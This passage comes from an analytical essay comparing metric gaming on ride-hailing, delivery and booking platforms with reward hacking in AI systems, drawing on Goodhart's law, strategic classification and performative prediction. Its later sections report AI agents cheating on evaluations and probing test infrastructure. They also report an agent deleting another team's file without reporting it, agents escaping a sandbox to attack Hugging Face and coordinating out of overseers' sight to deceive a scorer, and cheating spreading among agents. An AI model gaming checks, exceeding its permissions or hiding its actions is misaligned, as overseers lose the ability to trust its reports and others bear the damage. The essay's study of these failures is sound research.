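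Such a small sample can't rule out a weak link. Even with 46 comparisons, the highest count in Data Science Central, a standard formula gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about −0.34 to 0.15 for the correlation. The finding also concerns improvements to models that were already useful. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a blog summary of the paper, notes that machine-learning projects at Booking.com tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects.

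Bernardi and colleagues offer several explanations. A model may already have captured most of the value available, so further accuracy adds little. An improved model also tends to produce the same output as the old one for most guests. If the output differs for only 5 percent of guests, and those guests book 4 percent more often with the new model, total bookings rise by 0.2 percent, which is hard to detect. Some guests may also find very accurate recommendations unsettling.

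The remaining explanation is that the proxy metric no longer tracks the goal. One model, trained to maximize clicks, learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a guest was viewing. Guests clicked on them, presumably to compare, so the model scored well. But many guests ended up with too many near-identical options, and fewer of them booked.

Offline tests can also miss the bookings lost when a model slows down the page. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages by about 30 percent, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5 percent. A more accurate but slower model could therefore lose more bookings than it gains.

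Other evidence is more favorable to offline testing. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) treats an offline gain of 0.3 percent as a promising sign that a live test will find more bookings. In simulations, *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) found that offline scores predicted live performance, though each further gain in the score brought a smaller improvement. These results can fit with Booking.com's if its models were already so accurate that more accuracy would bring little benefit. The choice of target also matters. Airbnb's offline score gives credit only for bookings that guests did not cancel, which are much closer to what the company wants than clicks are.

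In Booking.com's trials, guests in both groups may compete for the same rooms. If a better model helps a guest in one group book the last good hotel room in town, guests in the other group can no longer book it, and both the gain and the loss make the model look better. A trial can therefore correct a misleading offline score and still overstate the benefit of launching the model.

A model that passes its launch test can also get worse afterwards. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) describes Booking.com systems that beat simple alternatives in their initial tests, but when teams repeated the comparison later, a simple alternative was in most cases no worse than the system in use. Another model, which recommended departure airports, lost one of its data sources and began suggesting the most popular airport in its data. Three teams shared responsibility for the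 model and its data, and gaps in monitoring and ownership had left it vulnerable to such failures.

### Choosing a short-term stand-in

Even a test without interference usually ends long before the most important results appear. A platform may want to know whether people will still use it in six months, but have only a week of data on clicks and return visits. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms almost always extrapolate from short tests because they can't run every test for long enough.

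The workshop's experts agreed that a change that helps in the short run seldom turns out to be harmful later. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest method, measuring the outcome of interest over a shorter period.

This is reassuring about time, but the two groups still compete for bookings. If badged listings keep taking ten bookings a week from the others, the test will still show a 28 percent lift after six months. Much of the public evidence also comes from search, media and social networks, where people return often, whereas a one-week test collects little data on someone who books one holiday a year. A platform also can't rely on average ratings alone to judge lasting satisfaction, because clients may give more stars without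 being any happier.

The experts identified a few kinds of change whose early effects often reverse, such as changes to the quality of what people see. Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had recovered by three months. Results from a short test would have supported removing Facebook's rules and keeping YouTube's old ranking.

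The results of pricing tests can also reverse. Guests may book a night months ahead or the day before, so a two-week test can count a night as unsold when it would have sold later. Airbnb typically tests its pricing algorithms for four months.

A short-term measure can also stop predicting long-term results once a team starts to pursue it. This is Goodhart's law, and it may apply even when the team chose the measure itself. Suppose past tests show that people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60. A team could exploit this by sending everyone a notification every seventh day. More people would open the app on the day that counts, but they would have no new reason to keep using it for the next two months. One workshop participant gave this as an example of "metric gaming".

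Past experiments can help a platform choose better measures, but they are easy to misread. If chance puts more keen travellers in the treated group, that group will click more this week and book more over six months, even if the change did nothing. Across hundreds of tests, this will make the effect on clicks seem to predict the effect on bookings. One remedy is to split each experiment randomly into two parts and measure the short-term effect in one and the long-term effect in the other, so that a chance imbalance in one part doesn't affect the result in the other.

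This still requires some long experiments, and platforms have few of them. Teams usually stop tests that are going badly, so they know less about how well short-term measures predict lasting harm than about how well they predict success. An overall average can also hide opposite effects in different groups of users. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes an automatic check for groups whose short-term measure moves in the opposite direction from the long-term result for all users. A booking site might use this check to find out whether a change that pleases frequent travellers is driving away first-time guests.

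Some companies may try to save more time by testing changes on language models that play customers. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that this adds a second proxy, because simulated clicks must predict real clicks, and real clicks must predict the long-term result. If each prediction gets the direction right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the simulation will match the direction of the long-term result 82 percent of the time.

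## How the cases compare with one another and with reward hacking in AI systems

A pricing test that counts shifted bookings and a driver who invents a passenger both produce a good score on a metric but little of the result it is meant to measure. They have hardly anything else in common. The eight cases compare as follows.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Who moved the proxy | Who noticed | Repair | Cost of the repair |
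|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-driver dispatch | Many trips, short waits | Pickup time of the current request | The dispatch rule itself, when cars were scarce | Economists with Uber's data | Surge pricing; matching that looks ahead | Higher fares at busy times; lower income for some full-time drivers |
| False signals | Relief of real shortages; lasting customers | Drivers logged in; trips recorded | Drivers, sometimes with hired bookers | Reporters, researchers and company fraud teams | Bans, smaller bonuses, a surge cap | Detection work; less money to attract new drivers |
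| Surge pay | A driver for every rider | A multiple of the ordinary fare | Drivers who declined short trips | Uber and academic researchers | A fixed sum per surge trip | Lower pay for long surge trips |
| Delivery deadlines | Fast, dependable, cheap delivery | Delivery time; share of late orders | Riders who broke traffic rules | Riders and a magazine | Longer deadlines; an assumed speed limit; points in place of fines | Perhaps slightly more late orders |
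| New York driver pay | The minimum wage for all working time | Share of logged-in time with a passenger | Uber and Lyft | Drivers, reporters and the city | A fixed rate; limits on lockouts | Less reason for companies to keep drivers busy |
| Amazon repricing | Low prices | Price relative to other offers | Sellers, through their software | A biologist and an economist | Price limits; checks against outside prices | Little for one seller; resetting has no tested repair |
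| Ratings and applications | Telling good workers from bad | Average stars; tailored applications | Lenient clients; applicants with language models | Economists and the platform | Private scores, hidden measures, new scales | New measures, which may drift too |
| Marketplace experiments | More bookings overall | Gap between the two halves of a test | The design of the test | Researchers with ties to the platforms | Tests by cluster, city or time block | Three times as many listings at Airbnb |

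### Intent, learning and harm

Only some of the people in the table meant to defeat a goal. Uber and Lyft knew which number their lockouts would raise, and China's professional bookers knew that their trips had no passengers. But nobody intended to cause wild goose chases, and clients who gave five stars for mediocre work were mostly being kind. Intent is a poor guide to the damage. Drivers' deliberate log-offs at Reagan National raised the price of a ride by up to $19, while lenient clients made the main sign of quality less reliable across an entire labor market. Intent matters more in choosing a remedy, because a platform can ban drivers for inventing trips but can hardly ban clients for rating generously.

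Most of the rules were fixed, one-line formulas. First dispatch, the surge multiplier's formula, New York's 53 percent threshold and the textbook sellers' multipliers change only when a person edits them. Software that learns from data is central in only a few places, such as Meituan's delivery estimates, the pricing programs at German petrol stations and a Booking.com recommender trained on clicks. The evidence in those places is also mostly weaker, because outsiders could not see the software at Meituan or the petrol stations. The eight cases are therefore better evidence about metrics than about machine learning.

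Companies tended to act on their own when a failure cost them money. Uber barred drivers in China who collected bonuses for fake trips, and it replaced the surge multiplier, which was losing it rides. When a failure hurt other people instead, companies usually fixed it only under outside pressure. Meituan kept its fines for late orders for about five years after Renwu's article. Eight cases can't establish a rule, especially since a company that quietly stops harming its workers leaves little evidence for researchers to find.

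### Goodhart's law in four forms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. In each, a regulator has a goal G but can act only on a measure M.

In the regressional form, M equals G plus noise, so picking the option with the highest M favors lucky noise as well as high G. Suppose a booking site tests many changes, and their true effects and the chance errors follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero. A change with a measured lift of 10 percent then has an expected true effect of 5 percent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents, considers this form the easiest to correct, because a statistician can discount the estimate. But discounting doesn't remove the bias from interference. The hypothetical "last chance" warning, which lost bookings after launch, had a measured lift of 32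 percent, compared with 8 percent for the shorter payment form. Halving both estimates still leaves the warning ahead, at 16 percent to 4 percent.

The extremal form appears when a measure reaches values outside the range in which people learned to trust it. First dispatch, which sends the nearest car to each rider, works well while plenty of drivers are idle, but it can reduce the number of trips the city completes once few are left. *Embedded Agency* notes that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than noise.

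In the causal form, the regulator changes the measure in a way that bypasses whatever connected it to the goal. Guests who like a hotel tend both to click on it and to book it. Booking.com's recommender raised clicks by showing hotels nearly identical to the one on the screen, which gave guests more options to compare but no new reason to book. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a system trained to get high scores from a reward model may write longer answers that are no better.

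The adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant count the cobra effect as an example. It is named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Similarly, when Uber paid drivers in China for completed trips, drivers faked passengers to collect the payments.

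The scheme is useful for diagnosis, but some cases fit it badly. The surge multiplier never had a link with its goal that could break, because it rewarded drivers for refusing some short trips from the day Uber introduced it. Rating inflation seems partly causal, because the platform's use of the scores inflated them, and partly adversarial, because this happened through clients who had their own worries. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the forms often occur together. They also take the regulator's goal as given, so the scheme can't determine whether Uber's trip-by-trip pay is failing at one goal or succeeding at another.

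The four forms also do not indicate how bad the result will be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, where pushing a measure further does not help the goal, from a strong law, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. When such gaps are not rare enough, hard optimization can do harm. Rating inflation looks like the weak version, since a rise from 4.8 to 4.9 stars mostly gives clients no useful information. The "last chance" warning is an example of the strong version.

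### A threshold that companies can pay to cross

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out a theory of gaming. Machine learning normally relies on the assumption that new cases will resemble old ones. This assumption fails when a decision matters to the people it concerns and they can alter their data. In the theory, a designer announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person can then change their data, and does so if the benefit of acceptance exceeds the burden of making the change. The designer must choose a rule that works well after everyone has responded.

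New York's driver pay formula fits this description, with the whole industry as the applicant. The commission's rule classified the industry by whether drivers had passengers for at least 53 percent of their logged-in time. Suppose Uber and Lyft were willing to lock drivers out for up to 4 percent of that time to pass. An industry with a true rate of 50.9 percent could then reach 53 percent. If the commission knew this, it could raise the threshold to 53 / 0.96, or 55.2 percent, which only an industry with a true rate of at least 53 percent could reach.

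The sorting would then be accurate again, but an industry at exactly 53 percent would have to lock out drivers for the full 4 percent to get the result it deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the social burden as the cost of gaining acceptance for people who deserve it. The paper proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in the institution's accuracy increases this burden. In that theory the burden falls on whoever seeks acceptance, whereas in New York much of it would fall on the locked-out drivers.

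The theory also assumes that the designer knows a lot. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) points out that Hardt and colleagues give everyone the same cost function and assume the designer knows it. *One-shot strategic classification under unknown costs* calls such knowledge unrealistic and argues that it takes "the sting out of Goodhart's law", because a designer who can predict every response can cancel its effect. In New York, each company's costs depended on the other's drivers, so even a commission that foresaw lockouts could hardly have calculated how many there would be. The commission eventually fixed the rate, which ended the sorting.

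### Forecasts that riders make come true

The feedback loops in delivery and dispatch need a different theory, because nobody has to be trying to pass a test. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. The loss ℓ measures the model's error on a piece of data Z. A model is performatively stable if

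θ* = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θ*).

In words, it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it changes nothing.

The invented delivery town shows how stability can hide problems. A delivery takes 36 minutes if the rider obeys the law, and the fastest possible delivery takes 28. The software sets the deadline by forecasting a delivery time of θ minutes and adding an allowance of a minutes. Riders aim to finish 3 minutes before the deadline, so they take θ + a − 3 minutes, but never less than 28 or more than 36.

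| Allowance | Stable forecasts | What riders do there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 28 minutes only | Break as many rules as they can |
| 3 minutes | Anything from 28 to 36 minutes | Whatever the forecast requires |
| 4 minutes | 36 minutes only | Obey the law |

The middle row is the most troubling. If a manager forecasts 31 minutes, riders deliver in 31, and the forecast looks correct in the records. If the manager had forecast 35, riders would have taken 35, and that forecast would have looked correct too. The cuts that Jin Zhuangzhuang remembered at Meituan may have worked this way.

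Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. For a simple forecast judged by its squared error, the guarantee requires that a one-minute change in the forecast move actual times by less than a minute. The town's riders respond minute for minute, so the guarantee does not apply and a whole range of forecasts can be stable. If the data respond abruptly, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above a half and 1 whenever it is below, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen to an app that sends every free driver to the district where it expects a shortage.

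A stable model need not be the most accurate one available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. They also distinguish two ways to predict well. A platform can learn how long deliveries take, or it can steer riders until deliveries take as long as it predicted. In the town, steering reduces the error of a 28-minute forecast to zero.

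The theory can describe Meituan's loop, but it accounts for the harm only if the loss includes traffic violations or injuries. Its basic version also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of earlier models. But a rider who has spent three years learning which one-way streets to ride the wrong way may keep doing so after Meituan extends the deadline, and an injured rider may not return.

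### When a proxy is hackable

AI researchers use the term reward hacking when a trained system scores well on its reward or test without doing the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for how a system acts. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of a policy under the proxy and J₂(π) its average total under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies for which

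J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A switch from π to π′ then looks like progress and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If it is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though that is the worse result, so the proxy is hackable. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, and can only clean a room or leave it, the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. Roughly, a designer can omit details as long as together they don't outweigh any single thing the proxy includes. Delivery platforms that counted minutes but not injuries were far from meeting that condition.

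Booking.com's recommender meets the definition exactly. Let π show a varied list of hotels and π′ show near-copies of the hotel the user is viewing. π′ got more clicks but fewer bookings. This is also the marketplace example closest to reward hacking in the usual sense, because a trained model learned π′ without anyone suggesting it.

Nearly every business metric meets the definition of hackability, including many that have worked well for years. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. They also warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a deliberately imperfect proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

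The definition is also symmetric, so a hackable pair remains hackable if the two rewards are exchanged. For a robot, everyone knows which reward is the true one. Uber's revenue and its drivers' hourly earnings also form a hackable pair, but the definition doesn't determine which of them is the goal.

### The boat race and the airport lot

The best-known example of reward hacking dates from 2016, when OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing. It drove the boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race, and still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

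Some marketplace cases closely resemble reward hacking in AI systems. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that fooled the model evaluating its success by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Indonesian drivers who falsified their phones' locations also corrupted a measurement without changing what it was meant to measure.

But in the boat race, the software under training found the loophole, whereas on most marketplaces people or firms find it and the software applies the rule they exploit. When drivers at Reagan National logged off, Uber's surge formula did not change. It raised the price because fewer drivers were available, as its designers intended.

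Anyone who watches the boat also knows what it should have done, because a race has a finish line. The Reagan National case had no such agreed goal, because passengers wanted a cheap ride home and drivers wanted fares that covered their expenses. An observer could say that the surge signalled a false shortage, but would need a view about fair pay to say what the correct fare was.

The researchers could also correct the reward and train a new boat from scratch, with nothing carried over from the lagoon. New York could not restart its market, so each new rule applied to participants who had already learned from the last one. Uber and Lyft responded to the 2019 pay formula by turning away new drivers, and later to the 53 percent threshold by locking out existing ones.

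### Cheating by current models

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, now engage in reward hacking in ordinary computer work as well as in games. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

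With 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences in rank mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between 4 percent and 50 percent. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

One incident from the tests closely resembles the marketplace cases. An agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion did free up space, and New York's utilization rate did rise during the lockouts, but in both cases the loss fell on people the metric did not cover.

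Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, just as interference can make a new feature on a booking site look more effective than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In one set of tests, described in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems. All five tried shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules forbade.

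*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating can inflate a score. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. In the second set, Kouremetis asked models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in the third, he listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. With these changes, the rate of attempted cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online towards probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more after a warning.

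The rule removed most of the behaviour it targeted, and some of the rest moved elsewhere. This is the closest parallel to what happens after a marketplace repair. After Uber capped the surge at Reagan National, the price still spiked, up to the cap.

Counting such behaviour is difficult in both fields. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or a language model judge, and that both can be unreliable. It proposes planting known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. A platform could do something similar with decoy bonuses, but drivers would lose income if the platform made a mistake.

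User reports about AI agents are plentiful but weak evidence, much like drivers' forum posts. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model sorted them and labelled 217, or 6 percent, as reward hacking. The complaints are unverified, and they can't show how often agents reward hack without a count of the tasks agents completed.

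### How cheating spreads

Drivers learned from one another, in parking lots and on forums, to log off together. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to actively manipulate a proxy but expected that to change, and by July 2026 it had. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Unlike the boat race, which was harmless because it could be reset, the attack on Hugging Face could not be undone with a reset.

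*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of copying in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

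Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop AI agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. By contrast, Uber's bans made at least one driver in Shanghai wary of fake trips, probably because a banned driver loses income, while a label has no consequences for an agent. If so, platforms that let agents work in teams will have to keep rejected cheats out of the shared record rather than just label them.

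### AI agents as buyers and sellers

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tests AI agents in a simulated market, where customers' agents search for businesses and negotiate with the businesses' agents. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers when the search results were very good, but they did much worse as the market grew. All of them also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

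A customer's agent that takes the first acceptable offer resembles first dispatch, which settles the current request before the alternatives appear. It would also give businesses a new proxy to pursue, which is response speed. A restaurant that gains more from answering quickly than from cooking well would spend its money on faster answers. The bias isn't reward hacking, since nobody rewarded the agents for speed. Models have also changed a great deal since 2025, so the experiment is better evidence that a marketplace should test how agents choose before it lets businesses compete to be chosen.

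Pricing by language models comes closer to the Amazon case. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices for competing sellers in a simulation (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024). The models arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The models earned the profits they were asked to earn, so the outcome is a problem only if buyers' interests are counted too, as with the Amazon sellers who reset their prices at night.

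In these simulations, researchers can change one instruction and hold everything else constant, which they cannot do in a real market. But the participants are also models, which may not bargain or plan as people do.

### An old problem in the theory of incentives

An economist might object that little of this is new. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collected cases in which organizations rewarded one thing and wanted another, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled the problem mathematically. If a delivery platform can measure a rider's speed but not care, for instance, each extra yuan for speed draws the rider's attention away from care. In their model people do some work willingly even for a flat wage, so an employer who values care may do best to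 pay nothing extra for speed.

The objection is right about several of the cases. Fake trips, declined short rides, wrong-way deliveries and lockouts are all sensible responses to a badly chosen payment, and each fits the pattern Kerr described. Incentive theory also produced some of the best fixes. Garg and Nazerzadeh derived additive surge from it, and Meituan's move from fines to points follows Holmström and Milgrom's advice to weaken the reward for what is easy to count.

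The incentive explanation has more trouble where nobody responds to a payment. The textbook's price reached $23.7 million because the product of two pricing multipliers was above 1. An ordinary A/B test overstates a gain even if every guest, host and engineer does nothing wrong. The boat had no wage and no dislike of effort, yet it pursued what was rewarded instead of what was intended, as people did in Kerr's organizations. Software that searches for a high score can find the gap between a proxy and a goal without any motive to do so. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces Goodhart's law through real cases and treats the overuse of metrics as a basic problem of AI that business practices make worse.

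Both sides have a point, and the practical difference is which tool to try first. Where a person or firm gains from influencing the metric, a better contract may be enough. With a recommender that maximizes clicks, there is nobody to pay, so the engineers have to change the target or check it against bookings.

### Limits of the analogy

Calling a behavior "hacking" assumes that the designer's goal deserves protection. That is fair for a boat-racing game, but drivers have interests that count whether or not Uber's metric includes them. If every departure from a platform's goal counted as a malfunction, a drivers' strike would count as one too. Using the term can also benefit a company, because a profitable pay rule then sounds like an engineering mistake.

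Reward also affects a model differently from how a bonus affects a driver. Training changes the model itself, so a cheat that scores well becomes more likely in future, perhaps in unrelated tasks. Faisal cites August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. The marketplace cases contain no evidence that a driver who fakes a trip becomes less honest elsewhere.

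Drivers differ from one another, and those who stay online limit what the others can gain by logging off. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so if one copy exploits a loophole, thousands may do so at once. But their developer can retrain them all together and rerun the same test before release, whereas New York's commission had to write its new rule, vote on it and wait to see what Uber and Lyft would do.
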